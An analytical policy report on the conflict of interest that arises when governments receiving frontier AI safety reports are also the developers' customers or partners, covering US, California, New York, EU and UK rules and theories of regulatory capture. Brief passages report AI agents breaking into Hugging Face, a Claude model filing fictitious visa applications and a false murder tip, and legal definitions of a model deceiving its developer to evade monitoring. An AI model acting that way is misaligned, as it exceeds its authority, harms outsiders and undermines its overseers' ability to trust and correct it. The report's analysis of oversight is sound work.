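# Conflicts of Interest When Governments That Receive AI Safety Reports Are Also the Developers' Customers and Partners

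## What developers report to governments, and how governments became their customers

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have told governments what their newest models can do and what has gone wrong with them, partly because the law requires it and partly by agreement. The companies usually learn of a danger first, so governments depend on their reports to limit it. But governments also want to use the models themselves, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts with all four of these companies. An official who learns that a model is dangerous may therefore work for an organization that uses the model or runs joint research with its maker. Such an official has a conflict of interest, because they have to judge the danger and also have something to gain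 or lose from the judgment.

Here, a *notification* is a report from a developer to a government about a model's capabilities or a safety incident, whether a law requires it or the developer has agreed to make it. The *receiving body* is the agency or office that gets the notification.

### One report, from company to government

In early 2026 Anthropic found that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at discovering security flaws in software. The company counted thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who knows of such a flaw can use it to break in until the software's maker fixes it, and 99 percent of the flaws Mythos found were still unfixed, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

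Anthropic briefed senior US officials on the offensive and defensive capabilities of its Mythos model before giving anyone outside the company access, according to a company official cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, were among those told. Axios's *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that an Anthropic official would not say whether the Pentagon had also been told. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, explained the briefings by saying that "the government has to know about this stuff."

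Officials now had to decide whether to try to delay the release, attach conditions to it, warn the owners of exposed systems, ask for the model themselves, or do nothing. According to Axios's *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, led the response, but the subject was a "hot potato" because the administration was already in a political fight with Anthropic. Meanwhile, Anthropic had settled the most urgent question itself by giving the model only to a hand-picked group of technology and cybersecurity companies.

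A person familiar with the intelligence agencies' thinking told Nextgov/FCW that the agencies wanted secure code and also wanted to use AI to find network vulnerabilities. A briefing on a model that can break into computers is a warning to agencies that defend them, but it is also close to a product description for agencies whose work includes breaking in. In May Anthropic held further briefings on the threat for the chief information officers of federal agencies, as Washington Technology reported in *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). These officers also have a large say in which software their agencies buy, so the people who receive a warning may also be potential buyers, though nothing in the reporting suggests that Anthropic was selling anything at those meetings.

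### Capabilities and incidents, duties and agreements

The Mythos briefing was a *capability report*, which is a notification that a model can, or may be able to, do something dangerous. An *incident report* is a notification that something harmful or unauthorized has already happened with a model.

Capability reports rest on tests that are often inconclusive. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the level of cyber capability that the company calls Critical. One way for a model to qualify is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On September 1, after more evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Any official who acted on the August statement alone would have done so without knowing whether Astra met it.

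Incident reports rest on firmer facts, but they come late, and only if the developer notices the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, until a week later. No reporting rule could have led OpenAI to notify the government during that week.

Developers now have legal duties to report in California and the European Union. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is about California's frontier AI law, SB 53. US federal arrangements are voluntary, including the 30-day pre-release review that Executive Order 14409 set up in June 2026.

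Reporting that is called voluntary may not be optional in practice. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic told the authorities that its Claude model had, among other things, filed fictitious visa applications with the State Department and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that notification was not optional and that it would not tolerate late reports. *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24, noted that the force named no penalties. Such a demand falls between an agreement and a law, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may still treat it as binding.

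### Where the idea came from

The current case for reporting dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed registration and reporting requirements to give regulators "visibility" into AI development. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is released, and that capabilities spread quickly. A regulator who learns of a danger only after release may be too late. The paper said regulators could get information through voluntary disclosure, mandatory reports, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. It also suggested that companies might have to report accidents above a certain severity, since every enforcement measure depends on adequate information.

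Several of that paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the developers' own staff helped make the case for oversight. In a footnote, the authors declined to say which new or existing agency should supervise the industry, though they called it "a very important question." They discussed government purchasing as a tool for safety, because agencies could demand better-tested systems by changing what they require of suppliers.

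President Biden turned part of the proposal into policy three months later. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models," meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The companies had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* that no model had reached the general threshold at the time.

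The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a statute meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, and proposed quarterly reports in September. Explaining the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau wrote that the government must be ready to ensure that these models "are available to the defense industrial base." It wanted the results of red-team safety tests partly to prepare for misuse by foreign adversaries and partly to work out which models defense manufacturers could rely on.

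So the government had an interest in supply from the beginning, before the large contracts. It is less clear how much to read into the wording, because the Bureau was using a supply statute and had to justify the rule in that statute's terms. Lawyers might have written much the same thing whatever officials privately cared about.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The administration later explained that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, AGORA's copy).

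### Governments as buyers and partners

Less than six months after the revocation, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contract awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) added that the department was working with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, to use that buying power for AI. These contracts are *customer ties*, in which a government pays for, or is given, a developer's models or services. A *partner tie* is an arrangement without a purchase, such as a memorandum of understanding or joint research. Official language tends to blur the two, as when the office's headline called the contracts "partnerships." The distinction matters because a customer has money and a working product at stake, while a partner mostly risks losing access.

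The sequence suggests a link, but it doesn't establish that the government dropped the reports in order to buy the models. Its stated reason was regulatory burden, which a government could object to without wanting to buy anything.

### Who receives the report, and who buys the model

How serious the conflict is depends on where the two roles sit, and there are three cases to tell apart.

In the first case, the agency that receives the reports also buys the models. The Defense Department and the National Security Agency both have a role in the review process under Executive Order 14409. Three days after signing that order, President Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An official at either agency may have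 to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release while a colleague is trying to get it for the agency's staff.

In the second case, different agencies of one government hold the two roles. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements, while the 2025 contracts are with the Defense Department. The split was unusual with Mythos. Two sources told Axios that two weeks after the launch, CISA had received a briefing but still had no access to the model, although other agencies were using it (*CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

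Dividing the roles is attractive because an office that doesn't use the product has no project of its own to protect. But both agencies still answer to the same president. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI, now called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also puts the center's budget at $10 million a year. Each of the four defense contracts allows the government to spend up to twenty times that amount, though it may have spent less.

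Finally, the body that receives the reports may belong to a government that buys little or nothing from the developer. The European Union is the obvious candidate, though how much its institutions and member states buy would need to be checked. In August 2026 the EU gained powers to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to a news report on the website of California congressman Ted Lieu.

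A recipient without such powers can be in a weak position even if it is fully independent, while a big customer can at least threaten to buy elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, relies on developers for access to them. In the autumn of 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold their models from the institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed course after a British minister lobbied for access, LBC reported in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

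### What it would mean for a report to matter

Does a report change what the developer is allowed to do, and would it change more if the government receiving it had no stake in the developer?

"May do" is deliberately narrow. It covers an order to withdraw a model or a condition on its release, but not a developer's own decision to hold back by itself. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 because its internal safety policy required it to. A White House official told Axios that the company "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The government learned of a choice the company had already made. Still, the prospect of having to report can constrain a company earlier on, though this effect is hard to observe. Anderljung and Korinek hoped the 2023 order would have this effect, because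 companies would prefer to have good answers ready when the government asked.

The second half of the question is even harder to answer, because nobody can observe how the same agency would handle the same report both with and without a contract. Researchers can only compare different agencies, or compare one agency's conduct before and after it becomes a customer. A stake could make an agency either more or less strict. An agency that relies on a model has good reason to want the model's faults found, and unlike an ordinary regulator, it can cancel a contract.

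A government may also fail to act on a report for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests. To act, it needs people who understand the report and the legal power to intervene. In January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek warned that if the Commerce Department learned that a developer was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what, if anything, the government could do. The powers it might have used, from presidential emergency authority to consumer protection law, had all been designed for other purposes.

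By the summer of 2026 that worry looked partly out of date. In June Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Both companies had won defense contracts the year before, so a government that buys from a developer can still act forcefully against it. Safety may not have been the only motive, though, given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

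A government that receives safety reports can also respond to a risk by warning those exposed to it. California's Office of Emergency Services issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, that warned public bodies about weaknesses in how they patch software and oversee vendors. The bulletin drew on Anthropic's claims about the model, and there is no sign that a formal report under SB 53 prompted it. Such a warning can prevent real harm without placing new limits on the developer.

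All this makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether an agency that does nothing judged the danger to be small, lacked the staff or authority to act, or was protecting a supplier. Secret rules make it harder still. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Congress could at least make clear that an agency has the authority to act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in early December 2026 that would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law at that point.

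## The theory of why a customer may act less on a report

For half a century, economists and legal scholars have tried to explain why public agencies go easy on the industries they oversee. In some explanations, the industry influences the agency through money, jobs or information, while in others the agency neglects its duty without outside pressure. Either could happen in a government that buys AI models, and the remedies differ. For example, a rule against lobbying would not help if an agency went easy on a developer only because it wanted to keep using the developer's software.

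### Capture by a concentrated interest

In *regulatory capture*, a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Accounts of it usually begin with the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase there.

Stigler started from the government's power to compel. An industry that can use this power can obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Politicians control this power and need votes and money, which an organized industry can supply. The public as a whole loses more than the industry gains, but each person loses only a little and would have to spend time finding out about it, so few object. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry"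 and run mainly for its benefit.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where the railroads mostly hauled goods over long distances, on which trucks competed less well. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. He admitted that a second test, of when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

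Frontier AI developers look like the kind of industry Stigler had in mind, since they are few and have a lot to gain from lenient treatment. The people a model might harm are numerous and scattered, and if the report about it is confidential, they don't know there is anything to object to. But Stigler's industry pays the politicians, whereas in a defense contract the government pays the developer. His theory explains why a developer would want a report to go unanswered, but it is less helpful in explaining why the agency paying the developer would go along with that.

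There is a hint in Stigler's licensing data that organized buyers resist attempts to restrict supply. States with large numbers of livestock began licensing veterinarians later than other states, and members of licensed occupations worked for businesses less often than members of unlicensed ones. Stigler noted that businesses had reason to oppose licensing. An order that delays an AI model also restricts supply, so a large buyer may resist it for the same reason, even though this restriction protects the public rather than the seller.

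Later writers widened the concept. Ernesto Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguishes a narrow meaning, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them, from a broad one, which covers any influence of special interests on what the state does. The broad meaning includes purchasing as well as regulation, so it would cover a developer that used contract talks to soften the response to a safety report.

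### What the agency knows and others don't

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled what happens inside the government, using a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows how cheaply it can produce but the legislature doesn't, so the legislature agrees to terms that leave an efficient firm with extra profit. The agency tries to find out the firm's costs. When it succeeds, it can tell the legislature or pretend that it found nothing. An efficient firm would lose all of its extra profit if the agency told the legislature, so it can afford to give the agency some of that profit to stay silent.

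The legislature can guard against capture either by rewarding the agency for telling the truth or by changing the regulation so that the firm gains less from silence. Laffont and Tirole find that the response to the threat of capture is to reduce interest groups' stakes in regulation. They also find that a group has more power when it benefits from the industry knowing more than its political overseers do.

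A safety notification moves the secret one step along. The developer has told the agency, but legislators and the public may still know nothing, and the agency decides how far the news travels. In the original model the firm has to make silence worth the agency's while. An agency that uses the model needs no such reward, because publicity might cost it the model. Both sides can be better off if the report stays in a drawer, and an investigator looking for a bribe or a promise would find neither. (Promises can also be quite open: a firm that publicly hires former regulators signals to those still in office that leniency pays, as De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue.)

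Even an agency that wants to act may depend on the developer to explain whether the test results are alarming and whether the proposed safeguard would work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that officials in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the firms they regulate, even when nobody is corrupt. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) observe that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have turned to standard-setting organizations outside government. They worry that industry experts end up making choices that belong to elected officials. Clark is himself a founder of an AI developer, Anthropic.

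*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. It examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This finding may not apply to safety notifications, because anyone can answer a public request for comments, while a safety notification has one author and few readers who could correct it.

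### One agency with two jobs

An agency can also neglect safety without industry influence. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explains how, by examining what happens when one person has several tasks and the boss can measure some better than others.

Suppose an official divides her effort between getting a model onto her colleagues' computers (*t*₁) and checking reports of its dangers (*t*₂). Both tasks are equally hard for her, so the burden of her work depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂. Her superiors reward the two tasks at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂. If *a*₁ is larger than *a*₂, every hour she moves from checking to rollout raises her reward without adding to that burden, so she does no checking at all. She will do both only if the rates are equal. But her superiors can't easily reward checking, because they can't measure the disasters it prevents.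 The number of staff with access to a model is easy to count, and President Trump's June 2026 memorandum told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when a strong reward for the measurable task would lead people to neglect the other task, it can be better to weaken that reward or even pay a flat salary. Another solution is to give the two tasks to different people.

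The legal scholar Eric Biber applied this reasoning to government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that agencies tend to underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. Environmental protection often suffers this way at agencies whose main business is something else. Congress can assign the neglected goal to another agency or give another agency a say in the decision. The conflict remains, but it becomes a dispute between two agencies that someone above them has to settle.

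### When to call it capture

Capture is easy to allege, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing regulatory capture*, set a demanding test for it. Anyone who claims capture should first give an account of the public interest that others can challenge, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. Because a decision can suit the industry by coincidence, they should also show that the industry intended the change and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it.

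An agency that sets aside a report to keep its software would not meet the last part of the test for capture. The developer may have done nothing except sell a useful product. The agency has a conflict of interest, but nobody has captured it, and a search of lobbying records would find nothing. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. By analogy, a reporting system whose recipients are somewhat too lenient may still be much better than no reporting.

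### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a customer's own interest changes its decision. The numbers are hypothetical and serve only to make the mechanism visible.

A developer reports that a new model may cause serious harm. Let *p* be the probability of the harm and *L* the loss if it happens. Restricting the model prevents the harm but delays the benefits, at a cost of *d*. A neutral recipient should restrict the model when the expected loss exceeds the cost of delay:

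*pL* > *d*

If *L* is 10,000 and *d* is 100, it restricts whenever the probability is above 1 percent.

Now suppose the recipient uses the model itself and would lose a benefit of *u* by restricting it. It restricts only when

*pL* > *d* + *u*

If *u* is 150, the threshold rises to 2.5 percent. For a report of a 2 percent risk, the expected loss is 200, so the neutral recipient acts. The customer compares 200 with 250 and does nothing. It does not act on reports of risks between 1 and 2.5 percent, even if it reads them carefully.

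However, the harm may fall on the customer's own systems. If the customer therefore weighs the loss 2.5 times as heavily, it restricts when 2.5*pL* > *d* + *u*, and the threshold returns to 1 percent. More generally, a customer that gives the loss a weight of *w* is stricter than a neutral recipient whenever *w* is greater than 1 + *u*/*d*.

| Recipient | Restricts when | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
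| Doesn't use the model | *pL* > *d* | 1% |
| Uses the model | *pL* > *d* + *u* | 2.5% |
| Uses it, and its own systems are at risk | 2.5*pL* > *d* + *u* | 1% |
| Uses it, and counts harm to outsiders at half | 0.5*pL* > *d* + *u* | 5% |
| Uses it, and gains 7,500 when the harm occurs | *p*(*L* − 7,500) > *d* + *u* | 10% |
| Can restrict others and keep its own access | *pL* > *d* | 1% |

The extra weight disappears when the harm falls on third parties. An agency that counts their losses in full again has a threshold of 2.5 percent, and one that counts them at half has a threshold of 5 percent. Surveillance is worse still, because a model that can search the private lives of millions endangers them but may benefit an agency that wants to watch them. If the agency gains 7,500 and the public loses 10,000, the agency waits until the probability reaches 10 percent. If its gain equals the public's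 loss, it does not act at any probability.

The last row covers restrictions that don't apply to everyone. An agency that can keep a model for itself while limiting its release to others gives up nothing. It may even gain, since a model that finds software flaws is more useful to an intelligence service when its rivals don't have it. A recipient with this conflict of interest could then be too quick to restrict public access.

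How serious the conflict is depends on whether *u* belongs in the calculation. If the agency uses the model to defend hospitals against hackers, the public benefits, and a neutral recipient should count that benefit too. The distortion comes only from whatever the agency counts beyond the model's value to the public, such as a manager's reputation or the embarrassment of a canceled project. An outsider would find it very hard to separate these interests from the public benefit.

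In the example, when the risk is 20 percent, everyone wants to restrict the model except the agency that gains as much as the public loses. This suggests looking for the conflict in disagreements over moderate or uncertain risks. Capability reports often describe such risks, such as OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in Astra.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

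So far *u* has been a fixed number, which assumes the agency learns nothing from the report about how useful the model is. This is unrealistic for a military or intelligence buyer, because a warning like the Mythos briefing also describes a useful tool.

Suppose a report doubles the estimated probability of harm from 2 to 4 percent. With the same *L* as before, the expected loss rises from 200 to 400. But the agency also learns that the model is better than it thought, and raises the value of its own use from 150 to 350. The expected loss needed for a restriction therefore rises from 250 to 450. The expected loss is still 50 too low, as it was before the report, so the agency's decision doesn't change. A capability report brings an agency that is also a customer closer to a restriction only if it adds more to the expected loss than to the value of the agency's own use.

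Developers need not intend this effect, but it gives a less scrupulous company a reason to exaggerate a model's dangers, because a claim that the model is too dangerous for the public may interest a government buyer.

Incident reports usually work differently. If a model files false documents or ignores its instructions, the agency learns that its own copy may do the same, so *u* falls as the danger rises and the agency's interests match the public's. The exception is an incident that also shows an impressive ability. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident was evidence that they were both hard to control and good at breaking in.

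### The buyer as enforcer

Being a customer also gives a government powers that many regulators lack. An agency can write safety tests into the contract and refuse a version that fails them. It can withhold payment until the developer fixes a fault, or give the next order to a competitor. It can do much of this without a new law, which is valuable in the United States, where federal reporting is voluntary.

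A customer can also see what an outside regulator can't, because its staff use the model every day, sometimes on classified networks that no outside body may inspect. They notice faults that never appeared in the developer's tests. By Laffont and Tirole's own reasoning, if an industry's power comes from what the government doesn't know, a contract that lets the government learn more should weaken that power.

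The argument is strongest when the buyer can switch suppliers. The Defense Department's 2025 contracts gave it four suppliers, and a developer with three rivals has reason to fix a problem quickly. But an agency that builds its daily work around one model finds it harder to switch each year. In the example, a new customer with a *u* of 50 would act at 1.5 percent. If the agency comes to depend on the model and *u* grows to 400, it would wait until 5 percent. By then its threat to cancel is also less believable, because the developer knows how much the agency would lose by canceling.

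Buyers also enforce what they want, which isn't always safety for others. A defense ministry and the general public both want a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak secrets. But they may disagree about a safeguard that stops the model from helping with surveillance, which the ministry could regard as a defect. A large customer can use its power to push for the removal of such a safeguard, as the Pentagon did when it pressed Anthropic to accept fewer limits on the use of its models.

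### Would a regulator outside government do better?

Ball, a policy researcher affiliated with several think tanks, thinks a central government regulator would have problems well beyond its relations with AI developers. He draws on public choice economics, which treats officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with interests of their own. He argues that a single regulator with authority over frontier AI would give lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies one place to lobby for rules that protect their work from AI, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review whatever an AI system produces in their field. He considers these groups at least as serious a problem as the technology companies, which in his view have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. He also objects that government has a monopoly on regulation, so a bad regulator doesn't lose its customers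 to a better one.

Ball has three practical complaints. Congress may not fund a regulator properly, and his main example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which was to collect developers' reports under President Biden's order. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, though a regulator of AI would need AI to do its job. Companies might also withhold sensitive information for fear that an aggressive regulator would use it against them. Ball would let developers opt in to oversight by competing private bodies, authorized and supervised by the government. Developers that met the required standard would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

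The government's own demand for AI plays little part in this argument. If anything, Ball expected agencies to adopt AI slowly, and an agency that hardly uses a model has a small *u*. The defense contracts of July 2025 made that a less safe assumption. His proposal still has the advantage of taking some decisions away from the people who use the models. But private overseers need income, and if it comes from the developers they check, they have a conflict of interest too. Hadfield and Clark's related plan would make the developer the customer by requiring companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, which the government would license and audit to keep them honest. The government would also remain a recipient under private oversight, since Ball's list of possible safeguards includes giving it models for national security tests before release.

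### What experts said about AI policy in 2024

There is little direct evidence on capture in AI policy. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, one of them with a group, that the first author held in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American civil society groups, and four with experts in the European Union and Britain. The team approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

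They defined capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. They then showed the interviewees a list of ways companies can exert such influence and asked which mattered in AI policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, industry influence on academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. The social or intellectual status of industry figures came up in seven interviews, and industry influence on the media also came up in seven.

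Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or never be adopted. Only three discussed the possibility that companies would use regulation against their competitors, the form of capture closest to Stigler's original examples. One expert complained that attention to text and image generation let other uses escape notice, including law enforcement, military work and surveillance.

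The numbers reflect what the interviewees talked about, not how much influence each method had. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the interviewees at random, and they warn against applying the results to other countries or a later period. A larger problem for this question is that the list they showed the experts didn't include the government as a customer, and the interviews took place more than a year before the Defense Department's contracts. Interviewees could add other methods, but the study hardly tested whether a contract makes an agency lenient.

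A newer study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), analyzed news articles about large international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a good record of what companies and ministers do in public, but they are unlikely to reveal that an agency filed away a confidential report without acting on it.

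### What one should observe

If Stigler is right, agencies would be more lenient toward an industry that is better organized and spends more, whether or not they buy anything from it. They would act mainly when some other organized group, such as banks exposed to a cyberattack, has a lot to lose. In Laffont and Tirole's model, leniency depends mainly on secrecy, so an agency would act more often on reports that legislators can also read, and less often when outsiders can't check the facts.

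The two-task problem can arise without an outside developer. If it explains why agencies neglect reports, neglect should be worst in agencies with targets for rolling out AI, and it should affect models the government built itself as much as those it bought. If the cause is instead dependence on the industry's expertise, a contract with the developer should make little difference to how agencies respond to reports, and they should respond better once they hire their own testers.

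The threshold example leads to narrower predictions. Customers and non-customers would both act on extreme dangers but differ over moderate ones. Customers would prefer restrictions that don't affect their own access, and would do least about harms to outsiders. They would also react more strongly to news that a model is unreliable than to news that it is powerful. If large buyers are instead good enforcers, their contract records should show rejected versions, withheld payments and repairs made after a report.

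The best test would be to compare how one agency handles two similar reports, one from its supplier and one from a developer it has no contract with. Leniency toward the supplier alone would suggest a customer's conflict of interest, while extra strictness toward the supplier would support the argument that buyers act as enforcers. If the agency were lenient toward both, the contract would be an unlikely explanation. But there are few American examples, because the Defense Department signed with four leading developers at the same time. The remaining option is to compare how an agency handled reports before and after it signed a contract, although the models and the politics changed over the same months.

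## What the laws and agency mandates say

Most of what frontier developers tell governments falls under one of six sets of rules: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act, Executive Order 14409, and the voluntary arrangements that CAISI and UK AISI each have with developers. They differ somewhat in what developers must report, and much more in what recipients can do about it. Most recipients can only read a report, ask questions and pass it on, but the European Commission has an express power to take a model off the market. Most recipients, or the departments above them, also have a second role that can create a conflict of interest.

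### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and cyberattacks. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

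The law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The false visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in the autumn of 2026 would probably not qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face might not either, unless OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

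Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to a confidential capability report. These developers must publish safety information when they release a new model, but don't need permission to release it.

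The office can forward what it receives to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary every year. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company that promptly reports an alarming incident has complied with the reporting rule, and the law gives nobody the power to suspend the model. The office is separate from the state's purchasing department, although both answer to the governor, so its main weakness as a recipient is its limited power.

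New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter deadline. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition.

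Stigler's theory suggests that an agency is more likely to act when an organized group stands to lose from inaction. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, which are obvious targets for a model that is good at hacking. If the department favors any group, it may favor the companies that AI could harm.

### The European Union

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay."

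A voluntary code of practice partly defines that phrase. A company that has signed it should send a first report within two days if its model has helped cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks when they place the model on the market, so the office receives capability reports routinely, without anyone having to decide that a finding is alarming enough to mention.

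The Commission can do much more with a report than California can. It can demand documents, test the model itself, and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it. It can fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026.

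The AI Office has a dual mandate too, because it also promotes the use of AI in European industry and public services and supports AI developers. An official who recommended withdrawing a popular model would be cutting off some of the businesses that colleagues had urged to adopt AI. A recipient of safety reports can therefore have a stake in a model without buying it, though the conflict is weaker than for an agency that would lose software it uses itself.

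### The testing institutes in Britain and the United States

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes AI in public services and has signed memoranda of understanding with several developers. The institute can test a model, tell the developer and other officials what it found, and publish its research. It is not a regulator and can't compel a company to hand over a model or to wait for the results.

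CAISI in the United States is in a similar position but has more functions. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST, its parent agency, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that its staff can see what the model would do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards.

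The announcement also describes the center as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, joint research and best practices for commercial AI. One purpose of the agreements is "driving voluntary product improvements." So the center checks the developers' products, helps improve them and represents the government to the developers. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also gave it the task of defending American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

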